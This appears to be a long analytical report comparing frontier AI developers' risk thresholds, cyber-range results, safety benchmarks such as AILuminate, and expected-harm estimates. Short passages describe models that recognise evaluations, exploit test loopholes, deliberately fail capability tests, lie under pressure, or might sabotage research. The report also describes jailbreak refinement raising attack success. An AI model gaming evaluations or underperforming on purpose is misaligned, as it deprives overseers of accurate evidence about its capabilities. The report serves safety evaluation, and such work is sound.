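OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore classify the same model differently under either half of OpenAI's definition. A model that could carry out the whole process for a known biological threat without human help would be Critical at OpenAI but might reach only the lower threshold at Anthropic. A model that made a leading expert much more capable, but couldn't replace that expert, could also be Critical at OpenAI without reaching Anthropic's upper threshold.

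Google DeepMind also has two levels, but its second is lower than the first, so it has no upper level of this kind. This "tracked" level, introduced in April 2026, covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google DeepMind updated when it added the level, describes the purpose as catching less extreme risks sooner. A model at the tracked level needs an assessment of its remaining risk, while a model at the critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

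Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have two levels, but comparing them by that count would be misleading because the same model could be classified differently. A model that helps only expert teams with novel weapons could move up a level at Anthropic or OpenAI but might not reach Google DeepMind's critical level. That depends on whether a team with millions of dollars counts as having "low to medium" resources.

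Developers with similarly worded thresholds may also measure them differently. Anthropic says it can't currently specify in great detail in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed its thresholds. It also warns that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is.

### Automated AI research

All three companies have a threshold for fully automated research, but they describe it differently. With this threshold, they are more concerned with what happens inside the company that built a model than with what a user might do with it.

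Anthropic's threshold for a "highly capable" model can be met in two ways. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means no more than five times theirs. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, for which Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. That means double both the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

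"Double the rate" means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computation each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together improve effective scale ninefold. Doubling that rate would mean an improvement of about 81 times (9 × 9) in a single year, rather than 18 times. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't the same thing, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

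OpenAI requires a larger change before a model is Critical. Its framework describes fully automated AI research, demonstrated either by an agent better than human research scientists or by several months of progress at a pace that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If automation tripled the pace of progress, that could cross Anthropic's threshold and still fall short of OpenAI's measure of speed. The comparison isn't exact, since OpenAI measures against 2024 and Anthropic against an estimate of progress without AI.

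OpenAI's High level is much easier to reach. A model reaches it if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Anthropic's current policy has no equivalent, though the company used to have a lower threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add an earlier or more measurable threshold.

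Google DeepMind has separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if the company has already used it to make AI progress "substantially" faster than historical rates, but the framework doesn't quantify this. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at approximately comparable cost. This seems stricter on cost than Anthropic's factor of five. Because the acceleration level describes something that has already happened, the company could cross it before knowing that it had.

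Despite these differences, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend roughly level 4 security for models that can fully automate AI research, on a scale for protecting model weights from RAND, a US research organisation. They also attach the same reservation. Google DeepMind says the whole field must adopt this level of security, and Anthropic recommends it for the industry but says it can't promise to follow it alone.

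Anthropic has admitted that its thresholds for AI research are hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, without waiting for a clear answer. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The current policy still addresses the concern behind the old one, through a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.

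The new wording soon caused problems too. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, and readers asked whether this meant faster progress or more productive researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant faster progress. In July it revised the threshold again, to deal with a case in which AI tools speed up research while something else slows it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the two effects might keep cancelling out. It said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

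That remark was about AI research, not weapons, although Anthropic also revised its upper weapons threshold in May. The research threshold is the harder one because there is no agreed unit for AI progress and, once a company's AI systems do much of its research, nobody can observe how fast it would have advanced without them. Anterola and colleagues propose a common measure of the pace of AI progress. OpenAI has suggested shared capability limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

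### One simulated attack and two companies in April 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both came out in April 2026, and both could complete a test that earlier models had failed. The test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. It imitates a company's network, and a model has to get through 32 steps to take control of it. Every attempt begins from the same point of entry so that the results are comparable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested successive models on it. When Anterola and colleagues wrote in July, nobody had independently replicated the results.

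They collected these figures:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

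The step counts come from runs capped at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), except for GPT-4o's, which were capped at 10 million. Models did up to 59% better with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every run with 100 million tokens might therefore succeed with more.

Full completions are a demanding measure because a single failure can end the attack. If a model had a 95% chance of passing each step and couldn't retry, it would complete all 32 about 19% of the time. It would need about 98.4% per step to succeed in 60% of runs. The steps aren't equally hard and a model can often retry, but this simplified calculation shows how a small gain in per-step reliability can raise the number of completions from two to six.

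The published completion counts for Mythos Preview differ because they come from two evaluations. AISI reported three completions in ten runs in April, and a more recent evaluation found six. The average of 22 steps probably belongs with the earlier count. If three runs completed all 32 steps, the other seven averaged about 18, close to the 19.5 that GPT-5.5 averaged in its failed runs. Six completions would leave the other four runs with an average of only seven steps, which would be oddly poor for a model this capable.

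Counts for GPT-5.5 also vary, between two and three completions in ten runs. Anterola and colleagues use two, from OpenAI's system card, the report published with the model. The reason for the difference isn't clear, but it matters little because ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 56% for two completions, 7% to 65% for three, and 26% to 88% for six. These ranges overlap so much that the results can't reliably show which model was better.

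The zeros are also uncertain, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would still fail ten runs in a row about 11% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 may have been closer to completing the attack than its score suggests, so the change in April may have been less abrupt than it looks in the table. The rise in average steps is better evidence that models were improving quickly.

By the counts available in April, the two models were about equally good at this task, but the companies' policies treated them differently. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 at its High level, so the model needed adequate safeguards before release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which was in force for most of the month, had no cyber threshold, but Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview's release anyway.

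This restriction was at least as cautious as anything OpenAI's High level would have required, since OpenAI can still release a High model generally if the safeguards are good enough. If Anthropic had adopted OpenAI's threshold, Mythos Preview would almost certainly have reached it, but Anthropic could still have released the model more widely than it did.

There may also have been a good reason to treat the models differently. The range tests whether a model can carry out a long attack, but it doesn't measure every skill that makes a model dangerous. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. A company that looked only at completed runs would have missed this lead. The model's advantage in finding flaws was less clear.

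The lack of a cyberattack threshold in Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have made the release less careful. As with Anthropic's later pause, the lack of a rule mattered mainly to outsiders. They could compare OpenAI's decision with its published definition of High, but Anthropic's policy contained no corresponding commitment.

The gap also affects what Anthropic must publish. Under version 3.4, its regular Risk Reports must cover at least the threats listed in the policy, which are chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. Anthropic can add an analysis of cyberattacks but isn't required to, though it has promised to explain how it chooses which threats to assess.

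The lack of a cyber threshold would matter most if Anthropic wanted to lift the restriction on access to Mythos Preview. Its policy has no cyber-specific condition for widening that access, or for releasing its next model of similar ability to everyone from the start.

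## What can a benchmark score settle?

A benchmark score can settle which of two models did better on the same tasks under the same conditions. It can't establish by itself that a model is dangerous, and it is only limited evidence that a model is safe. How much these limits matter depends on how people use the score. A developer can use it as the threshold itself or as an early warning that prompts slower and better tests. Buyers can use it as a public grade for comparing products.

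### Scores as thresholds

xAI came closest to making a score the threshold. In February 2025, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) listed benchmarks with thresholds still to be filled in. One was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. The draft threshold was "X% (e.g. 15%)", next to the 22.1% that expert virologists score on average.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) replaced the draft in August, and the company settled on two different numbers. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK. (MASK compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.) xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept both numbers in December.

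A rule like this is attractive because two people who see the same score must reach the same verdict. But xAI's biology and chemistry questions were an internal benchmark, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test. The MASK threshold was also lenient, since a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would have passed. xAI didn't explain why 50% was the right limit for the risk it had in mind, which was people losing control of an AI system.

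The company didn't apply the rule strictly either. It set aside the MASK result of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the rule had no exception for particular uses, and questioned why agentic coding would be irrelevant to loss of control. It also argued that the thresholds were nearly meaningless, so meeting them would be little evidence of safety.

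xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, drops both numbers and doesn't name any benchmarks. xAI now uses tiers of risk and bases its final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. This is probably a better way to judge a model, but, like Anthropic's rewrite, it makes decisions harder for outsiders to predict or dispute.

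### Scores as early warnings

Microsoft uses benchmarks earlier, in a "leading indicator assessment" that determines which models look capable enough to need a "deeper capability assessment". According to the text METR quotes, the deeper assessment then rates the model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. Stelling and colleagues complain that for the first stage the framework lists only categories of benchmark, without naming the benchmarks or the scores that would count as high risk. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a model should have been given the deeper assessment.

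A fairly crude benchmark can still show when a model needs deeper testing. A false alarm wastes some of the developer's time on unnecessary tests, but if the benchmark misses a dangerous model, nobody runs the deeper tests. So it makes sense to set the triggering score low and to elicit the model's full ability.

When a benchmark is used this way, a low score can be more informative than a high one. BioLP-bench, one of the benchmarks xAI used in 2025, tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. If Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, can't find such mistakes even with the best tools available, it probably can't guide a novice through a difficult procedure. But even if Heron finds every mistake, it may be of little use to someone who can't keep cells alive in a dish. A high score is therefore a reason to run the slower test, but it doesn't establish how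 that test will turn out.

### AILuminate and public grades

AILuminate is the best-developed public grade for chatbot safety. It comes from MLCommons, a non-profit that started out benchmarking the speed of AI hardware and software. It covers 12 categories of hazard, from indiscriminate weapons and self-harm to defamation and bad financial advice, and has 24,000 test prompts for each language. MLCommons publishes half of the prompts for practice and hides the other half for the official test, so that developers can't train their models on them.

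*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons turns a chatbot's answers into a grade. The software sends the chatbot one prompt at a time and records each answer. Several AI models then check whether the answer violates a written standard, and the software combines their results into one verdict. To train some of these models, MLCommons had three people label each answer in a sample and used the majority label. It keeps the exact models secret because a developer who had them could use them as a filter and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe product.

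The raw score is the percentage of answers that violate the standard:

$$S = \frac{\text{violating answers}}{\text{all answers}} \times 100\%$$

MLCommons divides a system's score, S, by a reference score, S_ref, to get a ratio, S* = S / S_ref. The reference is the second-best score among systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. At least two such systems will therefore always earn "Good" or better.

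The table shows what each grade requires. The last column gives the cut-offs in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft test of how well systems resist jailbreaks.

| Grade | Requirement | Violating answers, jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers violate the standard | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 7.7% to 23.1% |
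| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 46.3% or more |

These cut-offs imply that the reference system gave a violating answer about 15.4% of the time. A system could therefore give a violating answer more than one time in five and still be rated "Good". The true rate is probably lower than measured, because the judges are overcautious and often flag acceptable answers. Ghosh and colleagues argue that these errors largely cancel out in the ratio, since the judges make the same mistakes when they assess the reference system.

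The judges' errors don't cancel out for "Excellent", the only grade with an absolute limit. The limit allows 12 violations on 12,000 hidden prompts. A perfectly safe chatbot would miss the grade if the judges wrongly flagged 13 of its answers. These errors also make the other grades less certain, and the range of plausible scores for one system can span several grades.

In September 2025, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* listed grades for 15 systems, all built on models from 2024. Four were rated Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Two Mistral models moved from Fair to Good when MLCommons tested them with a filter on their output. The grade therefore applies to the whole product, including any filters, and a company that builds on the same model without the filter shouldn't expect the same result.

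The grade is also relative to other systems at a particular time. As small open models become safer, the reference rate should fall, and a chatbot that hasn't changed could get a lower grade. MLCommons requires companies that advertise a grade to give the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system tested and the date they looked up the result. It also warns that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk.

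A bigger limitation is that AILuminate's main test simulates only naive or moderately knowledgeable users who send a single message. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get many more violations from it. In a preliminary study they describe, the company PRISM Eval repeatedly refined its prompts and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

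The draft jailbreak test partly addresses this. Of 39 systems, 35 received a lower grade under attack than in the ordinary test, six of them by two grades, and none did better than Good. MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so buyers can't use the results to choose between them. It also says its judges make too many errors for high-stakes decisions. The test still consists of single exchanges, and Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) argues that such benchmarks systematically understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the PRISM Eval result is consistent with it.

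AILuminate is most useful for a company choosing a customer-service chatbot. It is much less useful for judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. It tests how a product responds with its safeguards on, while a threshold usually concerns what the model could do without them. A weak model may also score well because it doesn't understand the request. Ghosh and colleagues saw this in a pilot test with images, where some open systems seemed "safe by accident".

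### Which scores make good risk indicators?

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out three requirements for a benchmark meant to indicate risk. It must be unsaturated, so that the best models still score well below the maximum. The research community must have validated it. Its tasks must also be relevant to the harm, meaning that independent experts judge them to match something an attacker would need to do.

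Murray and colleagues judge validation by signs such as citations and places on influential leaderboards. These are signs of popularity, though, and a popular benchmark can be full of errors. Anterola and colleagues use a stricter version, which asks whether anyone has independently replicated the results. In July 2026 they applied the three tests to several cyber benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | Unsaturated? | Validated? | Relevant? | Verdict |
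|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | No, about 93% | Yes, by several companies | Partly, because the puzzles aren't attacks in several stages | Excluded |
| BountyBench, finding and exploiting flaws in real software | Yes, at most 5 of 47 tasks on the first attempt | Yes | Moderately, because it covers one phase of an attack | Secondary indicator |
| CyberGym, 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in real software | Yes, about 20% | Partly, through a single public study | Highly, because models must show that they can trigger a real flaw | Candidate |

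None of the three does well on everything. Their preferred indicator, the 32-step cyber range from the previous section, also lacks independent replication. The tests conflict somewhat, because other researchers need time to validate a benchmark and models keep improving in the meantime. Cybench is an example. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), it was one of two main indicators in the cyber risk models that accompanied the work of Murray and colleagues in 2025. By the following July, Anterola and colleagues had ruled it out as saturated.

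A saturated benchmark can no longer rank the leading models, but it can still be useful for assessing others. For example, a low score on Cybench would be informative about a small model that someone wants to release openly.

The 20% CyberGym score also needs some caution because it comes from a 2025 study. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5, but the two figures aren't comparable because OpenAI tested a different model on a subset of the tasks, with its own harness. Even so, CyberGym may be closer to saturation than the 20% suggests.

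Even a benchmark that passes all three tests measures only ability, so somebody still has to connect that ability with harm. Murray and colleagues do this by asking experts. For example, they might name a coding task and ask the experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if that were the hardest task its model could solve more than nine times out of ten. The resulting estimate depends on the experts' judgement as well as the score.

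They would prefer richer evidence and describe red-teaming and uplift studies as the most comprehensive options, but these take a lot of work and apply to one model, which soon becomes obsolete. For simplicity, they also leave out benchmarks scored by another AI system and those made up of many small multiple-choice questions. The first restriction would exclude AILuminate, and the second WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge that xAI named in its 2025 framework.

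### One model with two scores

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on another that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context (the text it can draw on as it works). The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models.

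Both scores are correct, but they have different uses. Comparing Astra with a rival requires the standard harness, because otherwise the better score might come from better software around the model. The higher score is the one needed to judge whether Astra can do something dangerous, since a determined attacker won't restrict himself to the standard tools. If a safety framework set a threshold at 80% without naming the harness, the developer could decide whether the model crosses it by choosing which harness to use.

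Developers want a high score in mathematics or coding because it helps sell the product, but a high score for weapons knowledge could delay the release. They could lower the weapons score by putting less effort into the harness, without falsifying anything.

The questions can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was for some time a leading benchmark of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower a model's score and earlier exposure raises it, but there is no reason to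 expect the two errors to cancel out.

Models can also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. xAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that a model might change its behaviour, intentionally or not, if it could recognise the test.

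*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models can tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

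This is most damaging for tests of behaviour. A model that recognises MASK might answer honestly there and lie elsewhere. Tests of ability are somewhat more robust, because a model can't pass a hard hacking task just by knowing it's a test. But it could fail one on purpose. A low score can therefore clear a model, as described in the section on early warnings, only if the developer also has good reason to think that the model tried.

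### High biology scores and novices in a laboratory

*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on written questions about laboratory virology, about twice the experts' 22.1%. The questions were meant to test the practical knowledge that people usually pick up in the lab. These scores alone don't show that a novice with o3 could work like a virologist.

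*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026, tested a more modest version of that idea. The trial gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic material. About half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

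The models didn't measurably help novices finish the work, but so few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of nine percentage points to a gain of six, and a gain of six would nearly double the success rate. There were also signs of a smaller benefit in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, although that difference could be due to chance.

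The trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. Developers had already released more capable models by the time the results came out, so the results are not evidence that current models are harmless. Murray and colleagues describe this weakness of uplift studies.

The trial is still good evidence against reading a biology score as a measure of uplift. Written questions don't test manual skill, and they already identify the relevant problem. A novice at a bench may not notice that something has gone wrong, or may not know what to ask. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold and OpenAI's High level both depend on how much a model helps a novice, and a VCT score can't establish that.

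The developers may still have been right to add safeguards in 2025, because a trial of this size couldn't have ruled out meaningful help for novices. A high score is weak evidence that the danger is real, but it is a good enough reason for precautions when a wrong guess could lead to many deaths.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Another worry is that a "safety" score may mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this across many models. The researchers combined standard benchmarks into one capability score per model, broadly similar to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and checked how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated strongly. A developer could use such a benchmark to report progress on safety after only training a larger model, which is what the title refers to.

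Whether the criticism applies depends on what the score is used for. Scores on a test of dangerous ability should rise with general ability, because the danger also rises. WMDP scores follow this pattern, which is not a flaw in a test used for early warning. The criticism applies when a developer presents a rising score as evidence of work on safety. Even then, a correlation with general ability doesn't prove that the benchmark is mislabelled, since a more capable model may be safer in some respects, such as by making fewer factual mistakes.

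Cisco still cites meta-analyses of this kind in 2026, but AILuminate's published grades don't fit the pattern very well. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters both received a Good, and the small Gemma 2 did better than GPT-4o. Fifteen systems on a five-grade scale are weak evidence, but they suggest that a benchmark of refusals can measure something other than model size.

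Researchers have also asked how well benchmarks match what laws require. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng and colleagues, 2024) drew 314 categories of risk from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and used 5,694 prompts to test them. *COMPL-AI* (Guldimann and colleagues, 2024) translated the EU's AI Act into technical requirements and matched them with existing benchmarks. The researchers then tested 12 models and found shortcomings in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness, as well as gaps in the benchmarks.

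A regulator can't treat a good result on either as proof of compliance. Much of the AI Act concerns what a company does, such as keeping records and reporting incidents, and no set of prompts can show whether the company did those things. COMPL-AI is also one research team's reading of the law and has no official standing as a test of conformity.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to match 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice tells providers to consider. More than half of the relevant questions were about a model's tendency to make things up. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI autonomously.

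Specialised tests for those abilities do exist. The UK's AI Security Institute has a benchmark for self-replication called RepliBench, and developers run their own tests of automated research. But these tests are laborious, and many involve a model working on a long task in a simulated environment. A provider that relied on the popular benchmarks could report hundreds of scores to a regulator and still have no evidence about loss of control.

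## Can the thresholds be put on one scale?

The thresholds can only partly be put on one scale. Researchers can in principle convert thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons into expected harm, meaning the average damage a model would add in a year. But when Anterola and colleagues tried to build common thresholds in July 2026, they used a test result as the threshold for cyber, found no usable threshold for biology, and measured the pace of progress instead of harm for automated AI research.

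They wanted a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, so that outsiders could check every company against the same standard. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

### Expected harm as a common unit

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued for a common unit in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). People worry about dangerous capabilities because of the harm they could cause, so a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on capability. A common unit also lets a company compare risks and avoid being stricter about a small risk than a large one. But because risk is hard to estimate reliably, they recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, rather than letting a risk estimate determine whether to release a model.

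Murray and colleagues turned this into a method. They split risk into how often people attempt an attack, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success does:

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. The harm a model adds is the total harm with the model minus the total without it, summed over all the kinds of attack it might affect.

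Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year on a certain kind of small firm. If 5% succeed and each success costs $200,000, the baseline harm is $10 million a year. After the release of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, criminals make 1,200 attempts a year and 8% succeed. The yearly harm rises to $19.2 million, so Heron has added $9.2 million. If its developer had limited it to vetted customers, and criminals had got a tenth of the benefit, the added harm would have been about $920,000.

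This could put two different thresholds on the same scale. OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes added harm. With good enough estimates of N, P and h, someone could estimate the harm a model at OpenAI's level would add and check whether Google DeepMind would call it severe.

A calculation like this also makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Two people who disagree about whether Heron gives "significant" help may not know why, but if one puts the success rate at 8% and the other at 5.1%, they know to investigate that rate. Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions can be visibly wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't change, someone has to explain the discrepancy.

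Small uncertainties in the inputs become large ones in the result. If experts could say only that between 6% and 12% of attacks would succeed with Heron, the estimated added harm would range from $4.4 million to $18.8 million. Doubling the success rate more than quadruples the added harm because the baseline subtracted from it stays the same. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for a range as well as a most likely value, then draw from those ranges many times in a simulation to produce a spread of possible damages.

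The method is also slow to apply. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which accompanies it, models nine scenarios, but a panel of human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one. The researchers also used language models as simulated experts.

A more basic objection is that an average hides how the harm is distributed. A million thefts of $1,000 and one billion-dollar disaster have the same expected harm, but most people would want different rules for them. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators in other industries more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single expected value. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly argues that risk managers need comparable scales but not necessarily a single value, and warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores".

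### Cyberattack

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold based on the 32-step cyber range, the simulated company network that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both completed in April 2026. A model would need stronger safeguards once it fully completes the range at a rate "distinguishable from zero". Everyone would use the same harness and a budget of 100 million tokens, and would fix the number of runs in advance.

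This is a sensible place to look for a threshold. No model had completed the range before 2026, a government body can run the test, and both April models would have crossed the threshold, including the one whose developer had no cyber threshold of its own.

The statistical rule doesn't work as described, though. Anterola and colleagues don't want the result to depend on "a single noisy draw", so they require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval to be above zero. This standard method gives a range for the true success rate after a limited number of trials. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the one observed would happen only 2.5% of the time.

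With no completions the lower end is zero. With one completion in n runs it is

$$1 - 0.975^{1/n}$$

which is above zero however many runs there are. For one completion in ten runs it is about 0.25%, and for one in a thousand it is about 0.0025%. The rule is therefore the same as "at least one completion", and a single lucky run is enough to trigger it.

Anterola and colleagues could rightly answer that one success, if scored correctly, proves that a model can complete the attack. But then the interval adds nothing, and the number of runs matters a great deal. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in 10 runs and a 63% chance in 100. The proposal doesn't say how many runs to do. If each company fixed its own number in advance, a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could plan fewer runs.

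One fix would be to require the lower end of the interval to exceed some rate above zero, such as 5%. With ten runs, a model would then need three completions to cross the threshold. GPT-5.5 would fall short based on the two completions reported in OpenAI's system card, while Mythos Preview would cross with either of its published counts. Anterola and colleagues chose zero partly because any other number has to be justified. That is a fair reason, but a rule that protects against luck has to use another number.

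They also describe higher thresholds, for models that find and exploit unknown flaws or break into well-defended targets, but don't put numbers on them. They will need to, because the best models first crossed the lower threshold in April 2026, so it won't distinguish between many of the leading models that follow.

#### The dollar figures

The paper also estimates expected harm. It starts from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, an estimate that Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) made in *Global Cybercrime Damages*. They combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for security spending. Their 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. According to GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, the work had extensive feedback but no formal peer review. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI,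 where Koessler and colleagues also worked.)

Anterola and colleagues then divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, choosing the inputs so that the damage estimates add up to that total. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year and $4 million of damage per success. They also assume that a model like Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, and that 60% of the new ones would succeed, because Mythos Preview completed the range in six runs out of ten. The added damage is then 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

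Each step of this estimate is open to question. The 60% comes from a simulated network. The paper also estimates the same quantity by multiplying the chances of passing each phase of an attack, which gives 8.4%. Using that figure would reduce the $12 billion to less than $2 billion. But the calculation counts only new attempts. If existing attackers also used the model and their success rate rose from the assumed 50% to 60%, that would add $20 billion.

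The authors are open about this. They call the inputs their own priors, meaning starting guesses that evidence should later replace, and say nobody should base a release decision on them. They also give AI no credit for helping defenders. But even on its own terms, the model doesn't support the threshold very well:

| Full completions of the range, in ten runs | Estimated added harm per year with public access |
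|---|---|
| 0 | $49.9 billion |
| 2 (GPT-5.5) | $55.9 billion |
| 6 (Mythos Preview) | $67.9 billion |

Almost three-quarters of the highest total comes from phishing, email fraud, basic malware and ransomware against small firms. The range doesn't test these, and the paper assumes the model helps with them equally in all three rows. On these numbers, expected harm is only 12% higher with two completions than with zero. If the threshold were based on expected harm, a model that had never completed the range would need stronger safeguards too.

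Anterola and colleagues say that the cyber threshold doesn't depend on the dollar calculation. Weaknesses in the dollar figures therefore don't affect the threshold, but it also isn't on the common scale, because it is a benchmark score with a harm estimate alongside.

They compare their totals with the $1 billion figure in California's Senate Bill 53. The law applies that figure to damage from a single incident, while their totals cover a year of mostly small crimes. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only for its order of magnitude. Still, $1 billion is only 0.2% of their baseline, so any tool that made cybercriminals slightly more productive would exceed it, perhaps including good translation software. Their firmest conclusion, that a model like Mythos Preview would exceed the limit if anyone could use it, is robust mainly because the limit is so low.

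The calculation may be most useful for setting a target for safeguards. To bring $67.9 billion down to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. That figure is only as reliable as its inputs, and would be about 7% at the low end of the cybercrime estimate and 0.7% at the high end. But without a figure like this one, nobody can check OpenAI's promise of safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk. To see whether a company had met the target, an auditor would measure how often criminals pass the identity checks, get round the monitoring or take over a legitimate customer's account.

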